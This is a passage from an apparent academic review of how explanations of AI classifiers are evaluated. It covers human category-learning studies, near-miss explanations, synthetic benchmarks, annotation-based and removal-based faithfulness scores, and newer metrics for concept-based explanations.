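Train drivers disagree about which scenes are dangerous, and people can disagree even about what is in a photograph of an animal or vehicle, such as a cat, frog or truck. The 2019 paper by Battleday and colleagues reports that people chose the label given in the ten-category dataset 95% of the time on average, but the figure for individual images ranged from 9% to 100%. For the image at 9%, either almost everyone misread a blurry picture or the label is wrong, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

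In the earlier study of birds and planes, the team estimated how consistent people were by repeatedly splitting the judgements of each image into two random halves and correlating the halves. After a standard correction, the correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. People probably disagree less on typical images, because the study's images came from a project that had deliberately selected the ones its models were least sure about.

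Researchers often leave out cases that labelers disagree on. Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses*, note that research on facial expressions uses only data that several trained coders labeled the same way. This produces reliable labels for the clear cases, but it removes cases near the concept's boundary, where people are most likely to need an explanation.

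The best objection is that disagreement is itself useful data. Researchers can test whether a model predicts the share of people who choose each label, instead of testing whether it predicts the correct label. Battleday and colleagues did this with about 50 judgements per image, which was feasible because almost anyone can judge whether a picture shows a cat. Getting 50 radiologists to read each of 10,000 scans would be much harder. And if 60% of train drivers call a scene dangerous, researchers have learned how drivers judge the scene, but they still don't know whether it was dangerous.

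### Participants already know a lot

People know nothing about an invented object such as a "glorp" when they first see one, but they already know about trains, people and accidents when they see a railway photograph. If a researcher shows participants an explanation of that photograph and asks which others belong with it, they can answer from their own idea of danger without looking at the explanation.

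People are good at filling in what a picture leaves out. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) reviews evidence that people recognize partly hidden objects, use the surroundings to identify them, and infer what lies beyond the edge of a scene. People who saw the animal and vehicle photographs without an explanation already averaged 95%, so even a perfect explanation could raise the average by only five percentage points.

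With real-world data, researchers also cannot control what participants have seen before. Battleday and colleagues consider this control one of the main advantages of artificial stimuli, since the experimenter can decide which members of a category each person sees. The same problem can arise with the model. Ilievski and colleagues describe a study by Li and Flanigan, who found that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on later ones, which suggests that its training data included some of the earlier material.

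The usual solution is a control group that does the task without the explanation, which works on real data as well as in the laboratory. A more ingenious solution is to change the subject matter but keep the structure. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) cites experiments by Muggleton and colleagues on whether people do better with rules that a program has learned than by studying the examples alone. One set of materials was about family relations, which everyone knows something about, and another had the same structure but was about an invented chemistry that was new to everyone.

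However, only someone who already knows the structure can translate it into an invented chemistry. A control group can be used without knowing the structure, but it shows only how much the explanation changed people's answers on average, not what they took from it. What they took from it can depend on what they already believed, as it did when Williams and Lombrozo labelled their robots "indoor" and "outdoor".

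### The model's concept may not be the human one

In a category-learning experiment, the participant tries to learn the experimenter's concept, so there is one answer key. Participants in an explanation experiment try to learn the model's concept, which may not match any person's concept.

Ilievski and colleagues explain how such differences arise by separating three meanings of "generalization": the process of forming a concept from examples, the product of that process (such as a rule, a prototype or a set of stored examples), and the use of that product on new cases. People tend to form sparse abstractions that they can recombine and apply to other subjects by analogy. Statistical learning systems, which include most neural networks, learn statistical patterns and probability distributions. Because the products differ, the answers on new cases can differ too.

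The contrast applies to some AI more than others. Some programs learn explicit rules that people can read. Others compare each new case with stored ones, much as the exemplar account says people do. The paper is a perspective piece from a seminar, so it offers a framework for thinking about the differences but doesn't measure them.

Mueller gives more concrete examples, drawn partly from tests of commercial image classifiers. One popular set of training categories contains more than 100 types of dog but no category "dog", so a classifier trained on it has to assign an unfamiliar dog to a particular breed. Systems trained on several levels of category at once might label a noisy picture of a hammer "product" or "metal". People can generally still recognize an object when it is turned around or reduced to a line drawing, but these changes affected the classifiers. These systems date from 2020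 or earlier, and newer ones may well handle such pictures better. But a model that makes fewer mistakes than people can still group cases differently, so the premise doesn't depend on models being worse than people.

A reasonable objection is that models should learn concepts close to human ones, because they learn from labels that people supplied. Classifier features have successfully predicted people's judgements, which is some evidence for this. Mueller is more sceptical and thinks any resemblance is as likely to come from the training data as from how the networks work. A resemblance that comes from the training data might not extend to cases unlike that data.

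Ilievski and colleagues object on different grounds. They argue that people and AI systems can work together effectively as long as the model's outputs match human concepts, however it arrives at them. But they make an exception for disagreements. If the model predicts one type of tumour and the doctor diagnoses another, the two need a way to compare the concepts and relations behind their answers. Explanations are supposed to help in such cases, so a researcher testing them cannot assume that the model's concepts match human ones.

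### Near misses when the rule is known

Two studies from the same group at the University of Bamberg illustrate these premises. Both explain a concept using near misses, which are cases outside the concept that differ from a member only in what matters for membership. Patrick Winston introduced the idea in 1970 to help a program learn concepts such as "arch". If an arch is a block resting on two pillars with a gap between them, the same structure with the pillars pushed together is a near miss. A tower of blocks is a far miss, because it differs from an arch in so many ways that it shows little about what an arch needs.

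Rabold and colleagues used near misses to explain what a program had already learned. They worked with inductive logic programming, a method that learns explicit rules from examples and background facts. For the concept "grandfather", the rule was

$$\text{grandfather}(A,B) \leftarrow \text{male}(A),\ \text{parent}(A,C),\ \text{parent}(C,B)$$

In words, A is the grandfather of B if A is male and is a parent of someone who is a parent of B.

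Suppose the program has to explain why Ian is Kate's grandfather. The algorithm first lists every pair of people in the family tree for whom "grandfather" is false. It then changes the rule slightly by replacing a term with its opposite, using a user-supplied list of opposites such as male and female or parent and child. Finally, it searches the listed pairs for those that satisfy the changed rule, and ranks them by how many of the people in the original explanation it had to replace.

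Changing "male" to "female" takes one replacement and leads to Jodie, Kate's grandmother. Changing both instances of "parent" to "child" takes two and leads to Mat, Ian's grandson. Of the 96 false pairs in the family tree, 8 counted as near misses.

Rabold and colleagues knew the rule, so they could check that these examples each isolated one of its conditions. Jodie, unlike Ian, is not male, but she meets every other condition. For the arches, the nearest miss differed from an arch only in that its pillars touched.

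The algorithm also worked on a third subject, files that a user could delete. Rabold and colleagues call this a real-world domain, but they generated the file system at random and set the right answer themselves by assuming that a file is irrelevant if the same folder contains a newer file of the same type. For each of two irrelevant files, 68 of the 80 files that did not fit the rule counted as near misses, although only one was in the nearest group.

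They then asked 73 people to compare a general rule, an example, a near miss and a far miss as explanations of the family relations and the arches. Since the participants already knew what a grandfather is, the researchers asked them to imagine explaining it to a friend whose culture defines family relations differently. For the arches, participants imagined building with a five-year-old son. They chose the more helpful explanation from each possible pair, and later rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5 for three purposes. The table shows the mean ratings.

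| Subject and purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family: understand the general concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
| Family: understand why a case belongs | 4.14 | 4.70 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| Family: understand what does not belong | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Arches: understand the general concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
| Arches: understand why a case belongs | 4.56 | 4.27 | 2.74 | 2.38 |
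| Arches: understand what does not belong | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

People rated near misses as the best way to show what falls outside a concept, though for arches they were barely ahead of far misses. For the other two purposes, near misses came well behind rules and examples. In direct comparisons, they received only 17% of the choices for family relations and 18% for arches. But they may work well alongside other explanations, since participants' favourite pair of explanations for the arches was an example with a near miss.

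All these figures measure opinions about helpfulness. Rabold and colleagues suggest that near misses could help people avoid including the wrong cases in a concept. Because the rule was known, they could have tested this by showing people new structures and counting how many non-arches people called arches, but they did not. Knowing the rule ensured that the near misses were correct, but it did not show whether they improved anyone's understanding.

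### Near misses when the rule is unknown

Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues applied near misses to a medical problem. Patients who are sedated or have dementia often cannot say that they are in pain, so staff have to judge from their faces. Expressions of pain look a lot like expressions of disgust, and a program that distinguishes the two would need to explain its decisions to the staff.

The data were videos of expressions of both states, recorded in a psychological experiment. Coders had marked when each facial muscle movement started and stopped, using a standard catalogue of movements such as lowering the brow and tightening the eyelids. Each video's label was fairly reliable because the experiment was controlled, but nobody knew which combination of movements makes an expression one of pain.

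The researchers trained two kinds of rule-based classifier. One used only which movements occurred, and one of its rules identified pain if the person lowered their brow, raised their cheeks and tightened their eyelids. The other used the timing of the movements, and one of its rules identified pain if lowering the brow overlapped in time with closing the eyes. Both reached 100% accuracy for pain across 37 pain videos, so two quite different descriptions of a pained face fitted the same videos perfectly. For disgust, the first kind again reached 100%, but the timing rules reached only about 61%.

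Rabold and colleagues had created near misses by changing the rule. Finzel and colleagues selected them from the existing videos, because they could not be sure that artificial ones would correspond to anything a real face does. For each pain video, they looked for the disgust video most like it. They represented each video as a set of features and used two measures of how much two sets $A$ and $B$ have in common, the Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient:

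$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad\qquad O(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Suppose a pain video contains a lowered brow, raised cheeks and tightened eyelids, and a disgust video contains a lowered brow, raised cheeks, a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip. The videos share two of five distinct movements, so the Jaccard index is 0.4. They share two of the three movements in the smaller set, so the overlap coefficient is 0.67. The explanation is that the first video shows pain and not disgust because the eyelids are tight, the nose is not wrinkled and the upper lip is not raised. It lists three differences, so its length is three.

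The study had no participants and measured the quality of explanations mainly by their average length. For the rules based on which movements occurred, near misses gave shorter explanations than far misses by both measures.

| Similarity measure | Near misses | Far misses |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 4.52 | 6.72 |
| Overlap coefficient | 4.65 | 6.21 |

This result is not very surprising. An explanation that lists every difference between two videos has $(1-J)\,|A \cup B|$ items, where $J$ is the Jaccard index, so choosing the video with the highest $J$ tends to produce a short list. The overlap coefficient is a less reliable guide to length because it ignores the size of the larger set. If one video has three movements and another has the same three plus 17 others, the coefficient is 1, its maximum, but the explanation has 17 items. This may be why one of the paper's comparisons goes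 the other way. When Finzel and colleagues compared all the timing relations in each video by the overlap coefficient, near misses averaged 69.76 items and far misses only 57.49, although they write that near misses gave considerably shorter explanations in all settings.

For the timing rules, the method found no near misses. The rules for pain and the rules for disgust shared no features, so every pain video had a similarity of zero to every disgust video. Finzel and colleagues take this as a sign that timing separates the two expressions, but it could also result from the way the rules were learned, because the learning method selects rules that fit one group and exclude the other. The low accuracy for disgust is another reason for caution. The researchers also warn that their explanations may not apply in general, because databases of facial expressions are small and the same state can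 look different from person to person.

The researchers chose not to use participants, and they planned experiments on whether the explanations help in teaching. Even without knowing the true rule, they could have asked nurses to rate the explanations, as Rabold and colleagues asked people to rate theirs. But without the true rule, they could no longer check the near misses. Jodie differs from a grandfather in one condition, and everyone can see that it matters. A disgust video may differ from a pain video in four or five movements, and some of those may matter while others are just habits of the person in the video. Nobody knows whether the disgust video is a near miss by the strict definition or only the most similar video in the collection.

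They also could not tell whether an explanation was right about pain, but they knew that it reflected the classifier, because the classifier consisted of readable rules. With a neural network, they would not have known this either. In the teapot study, where the model was a neural network, Finzel and colleagues trained a separate set of rules to imitate it and measured how well the rules' predictions agreed with the network's.

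### Categorization models on photographs and rocks

The strongest evidence against the argument is that psychologists have successfully applied models from the laboratory to natural images. In a 2020 study, Battleday and colleagues tested how well prototype and exemplar models predicted the answers of about 2,570 people, who each sorted 200 photographs into ten categories.

Their more flexible prototype models start from the average of each category's members and learn from people's answers how much each feature should count. For an image with feature values $y_k$ and a category $C$ with average values $\mu_{C,k}$, the distance and the probability of choosing $C$ are

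$$d(y,C) = \sum_k \frac{(y_k - \mu_{C,k})^2}{\sigma_{C,k}^2} \qquad\qquad P(C \mid y) = \frac{e^{-\gamma d(y,C)}}{\sum_{C'} e^{-\gamma d(y,C')}}$$

A large $\sigma_{C,k}$ makes feature $k$ less important for category $C$, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the predictions favor the closest category. If a blurry animal is at distance 1 from the average cat, at distance 2 from the average dog and very far from everything else, then with $\gamma = 1$ the model predicts that 73% of people will say "cat" and 27% "dog". Battleday and colleagues compared such predictions with people's answers for images that were not used to fit the model.

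The best psychological models predicted people's answers better than the output probabilities of the neural network that supplied their features did. The gain came mainly from ambiguous images, on which people disagreed. The best prototype model also identified people's second most common answer about 3% more often than the network did. So psychological models can improve predictions even when a network provides most of the description of the images.

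This disproves any claim that laboratory models apply only to artificial stimuli such as rocket ships and cartoon animals. It doesn't show which explanation is right, however, because the models are scored against people's answers. A model that predicts those answers accurately might still be wrong about why people gave them, and the fact that three analyses had three different winners suggests that this is a real possibility. Using these features is also somewhat circular, as Battleday and colleagues acknowledge, because the two classifiers had learned to separate the same ten categories with flat boundaries, which favours prototype models. They respond that prototype models also did about as well as exemplar models with raw pixels and edge directions, which nobody had designed to separate those categories.

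The 360 rock images cover three broad groups, defined by how the rocks formed. Each group has ten types, such as granite or marble, with 12 images per type. Geologists have named the types, so researchers can teach people with some of the images and score their answers on new ones. Researchers have also applied exemplar models to these images. Battleday and colleagues note that rocks are a narrower set than photographs in general and easier to describe with a few features.

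Rocks therefore have known labels, but there is still no answer key for which visual features unite each type. Researchers have sometimes made the problem easier by choosing which rocks to use. *Learning hierarchically organized science categories* reports that an earlier study selected certain types to make the broad groups either compact or spread out, and asks whether that study's results would hold for a larger and more representative set, like those in introductory geology classes.

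Some of the rock experiments tested something close to an explanation by showing learners expert descriptions of each type's features along with the images. The descriptions could direct attention to the features that matter, or make people concentrate on a few features and neglect the rest. *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning* describes the evidence on whether they help as inconclusive. But the researchers could measure the effect because they knew the correct name of every rock.

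### What carries over to real data

Laboratory scoring relies on an answer key for the structure of the concept, which is missing for real-world data. Without it, a researcher cannot mark a participant's stated rule as right or wrong, confirm that a near miss differs only in what matters, or choose test items that are certain to separate a rule from a prototype. Other answer keys may still be available. The rock studies and the pain study had labels, and anyone who can run a model can check its output for a new case. However, researchers can only use these keys to answer different questions. If people become better at naming rocks after seeing an explanation, it has taught them something about rocks, but it may have misrepresented the model.

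Researchers can still use the laboratory designs on real-world data. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output, first on training cases and then on new ones without feedback, as in the laboratory. Researchers can also still use informative test items, but they have to find them in the data or create them by editing images, and an edited image may also differ in ways they didn't intend.

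As controls, some participants can do the task without an explanation, and others can see a far miss or randomly chosen images instead of a near miss. These comparisons matter more with real data than in the laboratory, because people who know about trains will get many answers right whatever they see. Using material that participants don't know well also helps, provided they can still understand the task.

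Prototype and exemplar models can still describe people's answers on real-world data. A researcher could fit them to participants' choices with and without an explanation to see whether the explanation changed which features people relied on. The result can depend heavily on the features chosen for the analysis, so it would be sensible to repeat it with several feature sets and trust only the findings that stay the same across them.

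## Substitutes for the missing answer: synthetic data, human annotations and faithfulness scores

Researchers who score explanations without a user study need a substitute for the model's actual reasons. They make artificial data in which they decide what determines the label, ask people to mark what matters in real images, or remove parts of the input and see how the model's output changes. All three can be useful, but none measures exactly how well an explanation matches the model's reasons.

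### Artificial birds and coloured blocks

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built a dataset of computer-generated birds. Every bird has the same body and five parts that vary. They made 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which combine in 2,592 ways, and picked 50 combinations at random as species. They then rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with different viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

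Because the designers control the rendering, they can produce the same bird without its beak. With a real photograph, someone would have to paint over the beak, and the paint itself might change the model's output. Hesse and colleagues also included birds with missing parts in the training images, so that removing a part would not produce an image unlike those the model was trained on.

One of their tests compares the explanation with the design. For each species, they know which sets of parts are enough to identify it. The beak and tail are enough if no other species has the same two, but the wings and feet might be enough too. An accurate model must use at least one such set, but the design doesn't show which, so the test scores the explanation against the set that matches it best. An explanation that names the beak and tail then gets a full score even if the model used the wings and feet.

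Another of their tests removes each part in turn, records how far the model's score for the species falls, and checks whether the explanation ranks the parts in the order of those falls. This comes closer to measuring what the model relies on, but it assumes that each part contributes separately. If a model recognizes a species by either its beak or its tail, removing one of them changes the score little, so both look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this simplification but argue that some simplification is necessary, because only the model itself is a complete account of what it does.

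Tests on the dataset covered 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. The methods tended to find the important parts but were poor at ranking them. The dataset also exposed problems with ProtoPNet, a network that explains its decisions by matching patches of a new image to similar-looking patches from training images. Of 1,000 patches in test images, only 510 showed any of the same parts as the training patch they were matched to, and about a quarter showed no bird part.

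Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A model answers questions about each scene, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Only the sphere matters for that question, so a correct heatmap should highlight it. One of their scores measures the overlap as

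$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

where $R_p$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $p$ and $G$ is the set of pixels that belong to the relevant object. If the values add up to 200 over the whole image and to 150 on the sphere, the mass accuracy is 0.75. The heatmap doesn't have to cover the whole sphere to score well, which is sensible because the model may need only part of it.

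For harder questions, the designers know everything about how the scene and the label were made, but they still don't have a single right answer for which pixels an explanation should highlight. If the question is how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the relevant pixels could be the cube alone, or the cube and the objects counted. Arras and colleagues made three masks of relevant pixels for each complex question, with different assumptions about which objects to include.

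The designers also had to stop the model from using cues they had not intended. They put every scene on the same plain grey surface so that the background was uninformative. They placed many objects close together or partly behind each other, since a model might otherwise recognize an object's shape from the empty space around it. A model may still use shortcuts that the designers did not anticipate.

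DFKI, a German AI research centre, points out in its online catalogue of evaluation methods that these comparisons assume an accurate model uses the intended features. It also mentions a recommendation to score only cases in which the model is both correct and confident. This removes cases that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, but a model that relies on a shortcut can also be correct and confident. Researchers can be surer of what the model relies on if they plant a fault and confirm that it changes the output.

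Scores on synthetic benchmarks may also be better than the same methods would achieve in practice. Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each explanation method, and ten ways of combining the values for red, green and blue, and reported the best result. They could identify the best result because they knew the right explanations. Someone explaining a real photograph has to choose the settings without knowing which are best.

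### Agreement with human annotators

To apply an overlap score to real photographs, researchers need someone to mark the relevant region. They often reuse outlines or boxes drawn to train object detectors. In the "pointing game", an explanation passes if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the marked region. Another common score, intersection over union, divides the area that the highlight and the marked region share by the total area they cover.

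Scores based on human annotations measure whether the explanation agrees with people. Suppose an annotator outlines the person in the railway photograph, but the model called the scene dangerous because of the embankment. A faithful heatmap would highlight the embankment and score near zero. A heatmap method that simply traces prominent outlines would score much higher. The score would therefore favour the worse explanation when the model's reasons differ from a person's, which is when people most need a good explanation.

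Arras and colleagues cite work in which image classifiers failed to recognize a cow on a beach and detected a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. Both mistakes suggest that the classifiers relied on the surroundings. Arras and colleagues also note that always pointing to the centre of the image does well in tests based on object location, because photographers tend to put the object there. Intersection over union also penalizes a heatmap for covering only the cow's head, even if the model used only the head.

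The DFKI catalogue treats comparison with human annotations as a test of plausibility, and comparison with synthetic data as a test of faithfulness, provided the data allow only one valid reason for each label. It adds that a model may use a valid reason that the annotators did not think of. A low score against human annotations therefore doesn't show whether the explanation is wrong, the model uses a spurious cue, or the model uses a useful cue that the annotators missed.

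Researchers can also ask people to rate the explanations. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) gathered about 633,000 ratings from 24 people, covering 1,000 images and 20 explanation methods. One question was whether the explanation matched how the rater would explain the predicted class. The researchers then trained a network to predict the ratings, so that developers could estimate how people would rate a new explanation without asking them. They propose using this predicted rating in addition to a faithfulness score.

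### Removing parts of the input

Faithfulness scores need no annotators and no special data. The researcher removes what the explanation says is important and runs the model again. One such score, comprehensiveness, is

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \setminus R)$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score for the class it predicted, $R$ is the part of the input that the explanation selects, and $x \setminus R$ is the input without that part. A large fall suggests that the model needed what the explanation selected. A related score, sufficiency, keeps only the selected part and removes everything else. This time the fall should be small, because the selected part should be enough to support the prediction.

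The two scores can rank different explanations highest. Suppose the model gives the railway photograph a score of 0.90 for "dangerous" and treats a warning sign in the background much as it treats a person. One explanation selects the person and another selects the tracks.

| Selected part | Score without it | Fall (should be large) | Score with nothing else | Fall (should be small) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
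| Person | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Tracks | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The tracks score better as an explanation on comprehensiveness, because the sign makes up for the missing person, but the person scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three widely used scores, namely comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Researchers compute infidelity by changing the input at random many times, using the attribution scores to predict how much the output should change each time, and averaging the squared errors.

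Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores disagree because each tests a different claim about the model. An explanation could mean that the model needed these features, that these features were enough, or that its numbers predict what happens when the input changes. They think "faithfulness" is too vague to settle which claim matters, so researchers have to justify their choice by what the explanation is for. For example, US lenders must send rejected applicants notices giving the main reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the purpose of the notices justified some of its choices but left others open. Their argument seems right, but it gives developers some freedom to pick the score on which their method does best, so it would be safer to choose the score before seeing the results.

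Some checks are also easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a check on whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a reference input. Some methods pass by design. But a method could get the total right and still divide it wrongly among the features.

A more practical difficulty is that a removed pixel has to be replaced with something, such as black, grey, noise or a blurred version of the surroundings. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of replacement affects two popular scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's score falls. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the replacement and measures how quickly the model's score rises as the important pixels return. Using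 more than 2,000 photographs and over 15 explanation methods, Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods by deletion depended heavily on the replacement.

They proved that this can happen even with a model that just multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one pixel has brightness 0.2 and weight 3, and another has brightness 0.9 and weight 1. Turning them black lowers the output by 0.6 and 0.9, so the second pixel looks more important. But the same amount of noise changes the output three times as much when added to the first pixel as when added to the second. An explanation method that multiplies brightness by weight will therefore do best when pixels are turned black, and one that uses the weights alone will do best when noise is added, although neither is wrong about the model.

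The rankings by insertion were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues think the stability is misleading. About 80% of the insertion score came from images quite unlike the training data, and the model's behaviour on such images may mean little. They also found that existing replacements that removed more information made the images less natural. They propose generating a replacement image for each model that leaves the model's last internal layer close to zero, which improves this trade-off.

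Researchers can also remove the supposedly important pixels from the images and train a new model on the altered images, so that it gets used to them. If the new model does much worse, the pixels probably carried useful information. However, as Arras and colleagues point out, this no longer tests the model being explained.

Similar problems arise with text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that explanation methods for language models distribute their scores differently, so the usual tests may remove more information for one method than for another. The paper corrects for this expected loss to make the comparison fairer.

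Despite these problems, developers have started to build methods around the scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes explanations for insertion and deletion, and measures success by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. The paper uses two kinds of replacement because this choice is known to affect the results. A high score is still weaker evidence when a method was designed to achieve it, since the method may have learned to exploit the model's response to grey patches or blur.

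A large difference between two methods on these scores is worth taking seriously if it persists across several replacements and definitions, but a small difference on a single score is not.

### How correct an explanation has to be

Even a perfect faithfulness score would not show how much faithfulness people need. Baer and colleagues studied this question by asking people to predict a simulated AI's answers from highlighted curves. Each curve was a random line of 200 points, to which the researchers added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) spanning 30 points. The random part contained peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily spot the added one. A heatmap highlighted where to look but did not show whether the answer was A or B. To make the highlight less correct, the researchers moved it sideways so that part of it missed the added peak or valley.

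The 200 participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it. The two classes were equally common, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Highlight correct | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 14.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. They interpret these results as evidence of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference.

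The evidence for a threshold is not very strong, because a steady decline down to the level of guessing would look much the same. Accuracy fell by similar amounts between 100% and 85% (6.6 points) and between 85% and 70% (8.1 points). At 70%, people were only about four points above guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall further.

Individual scores varied widely around the averages. When the highlights were fully correct, some participants did very well and others did no better than chance. When the highlights were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

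Of the 23 people who got at least 80% right with fully correct highlights, 12 described the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have known what to look for but struggled to put it into words. Others may have learned to use the highlights without understanding what the AI was supposedly doing. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlights, not the curve underneath.

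Even with fully correct highlights (the 100% level), people's ratings of the explanations were only loosely related to how accurately they predicted, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.43 for the five statements they rated. At the other levels, the correlations were mostly close to zero, even at 85%, where some people still predicted well. Many people also felt that they understood the AI when they did not. At the 55% level, where people's accuracy was barely above chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at the 100% level.

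### From synthetic curves to real data

The percentages from this study should not be applied to a real system. In the experiment, "70% correct" means that 70% of the highlight covered the stretch that determined the answer, which is not what a removal score of 0.7 measures. The study also only moved a single highlight sideways, while real explanations can be wrong in other ways, such as missing one of several reasons or always favouring sharp edges.

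The simulated AI was also always right, so a correct explanation showed people both what the AI used and what really determined the class. The study therefore cannot show how people would react to an explanation that is right about the model but wrong about the task.

Prior knowledge could change the results in either direction. Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves so that people could not rely on what they already knew. A train driver who saw a slightly misplaced highlight might easily guess that the person next to it was what mattered. But a driver might also believe an incorrect explanation because it matched their own idea of danger. Researchers who used real images in earlier studies found no clear link between faithfulness scores and how well people predicted the model's behavior, but the methods they compared also differed in appearance and complexity.

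Every participant saw some explanation, so the study also leaves open whether a highlight that is 70% correct is useless or misleading. A control group without highlights would have helped answer this.

The main lesson for real data is that a high faithfulness score is not enough to show that an explanation helps, because many people failed a simple task with one rule even when the explanations were perfectly correct. Only a study on real data could show how common this problem is there.

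### Concepts that change with the dataset

Concept-based explanations are harder to test because they also depend on where the concepts come from. Many methods use a "probe" dataset of images in which people have labelled concepts such as beds, dogs and trees. These methods run the model on the images and look for connections between the labels and what happens inside the model.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the choice of probe dataset can greatly affect an explanation. They explained the same scene classifier using two common datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The concepts that explained the class "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with ADE20k, but were a plaything and a road with Pascal. A method that names what individual units of the network respond to gave 60 of the 123 units tested very different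 labels depending on the dataset. It labelled one unit a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

A unit could respond to both pool tables and horses, so both labels would be partly right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that the concept from the other dataset usually scored too low to count as a match. They suspect the differences arise because the datasets contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

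They also questioned whether the model could be using the named concepts at all. An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of toilets and bathtubs suggests that the model first recognizes those objects and then infers the room. But when they trained simple classifiers to detect the concepts, most concepts were harder to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. This was true of all five main concepts for "bathroom", including the toilet and the bathtub. The model might still use some rough sign of a toilet, but the result makes it less likely that it recognizes the objects first and infers the room from them.

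Long lists of concepts are also hard for people to use. In a study with 125 participants, people recognized about 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when there were 8 to consider, and 57% when there were 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, while existing methods used hundreds or thousands.

### Newer scores for concepts

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams developed ways to measure whether concept-based explanations are right. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) tested a popular method on photographs of 200 bird species in which people had recorded 112 features, such as wing colour and beak shape. The method takes a trained network, finds an internal direction for each feature and uses these directions to predict the species.

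When the method predicted the species correctly, the concept it ranked as most important was visible in the photograph only 55% of the time. For an American redstart with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". The method was also poor at locating concepts. The most strongly highlighted twelfth of the image contained the centre of the relevant body part 13% of the time, compared with about 8% for a twelfth chosen at random.

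These are annotation scores, so they have the weakness described above. The model may have relied on the internal direction named "white throat", and that direction may respond to something else that often appears with white throats. But the name is part of the explanation, so a user who reads it would be misled. It is therefore more reasonable to require agreement with human annotations for named concepts than for heatmaps. Aysel and colleagues describe their scores as sanity checks, not as measures of how useful an explanation is.

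Other researchers adapted removal scores. *FACE* (2025) removes the most important concepts one by one from the model's internal activity and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) changes the image regions where a concept appears and checks whether the concept's measured strength changes with them. The results depended strongly on the concept, so *ConceptSMILE* recommends checking each concept individually instead of trusting a whole method.

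Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that removal is no more reliable for concepts than for pixels. Setting a concept's strength to zero may not remove it completely, or may disturb other concepts, and it can put the network into a state no real image would produce. They propose instead to reconstruct the model's output from the explanation. If an explanation gives "wheel" a strength of 0.8 and an importance of 5, and "window" a strength of 0.5 and an importance of 2, the predicted score for "car" is 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. The further this prediction is from the model's actual score, the less faithful the explanation. Their measure, SURF, makes this comparison for every class, not just the one the model chose.

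Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures themselves on explanations whose relative quality they knew. They took the weights of the network's last layer as a perfect explanation, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally randomized the concepts as well. One earlier measure gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances because it never used the importances. A version of another measure matched the model's top class 9% of the time with the perfect explanation and 98% of the time with the completely random one. This version trained a small extra network to turn concepts into outputs, and that network could apparently match the top class without meaningful concepts.

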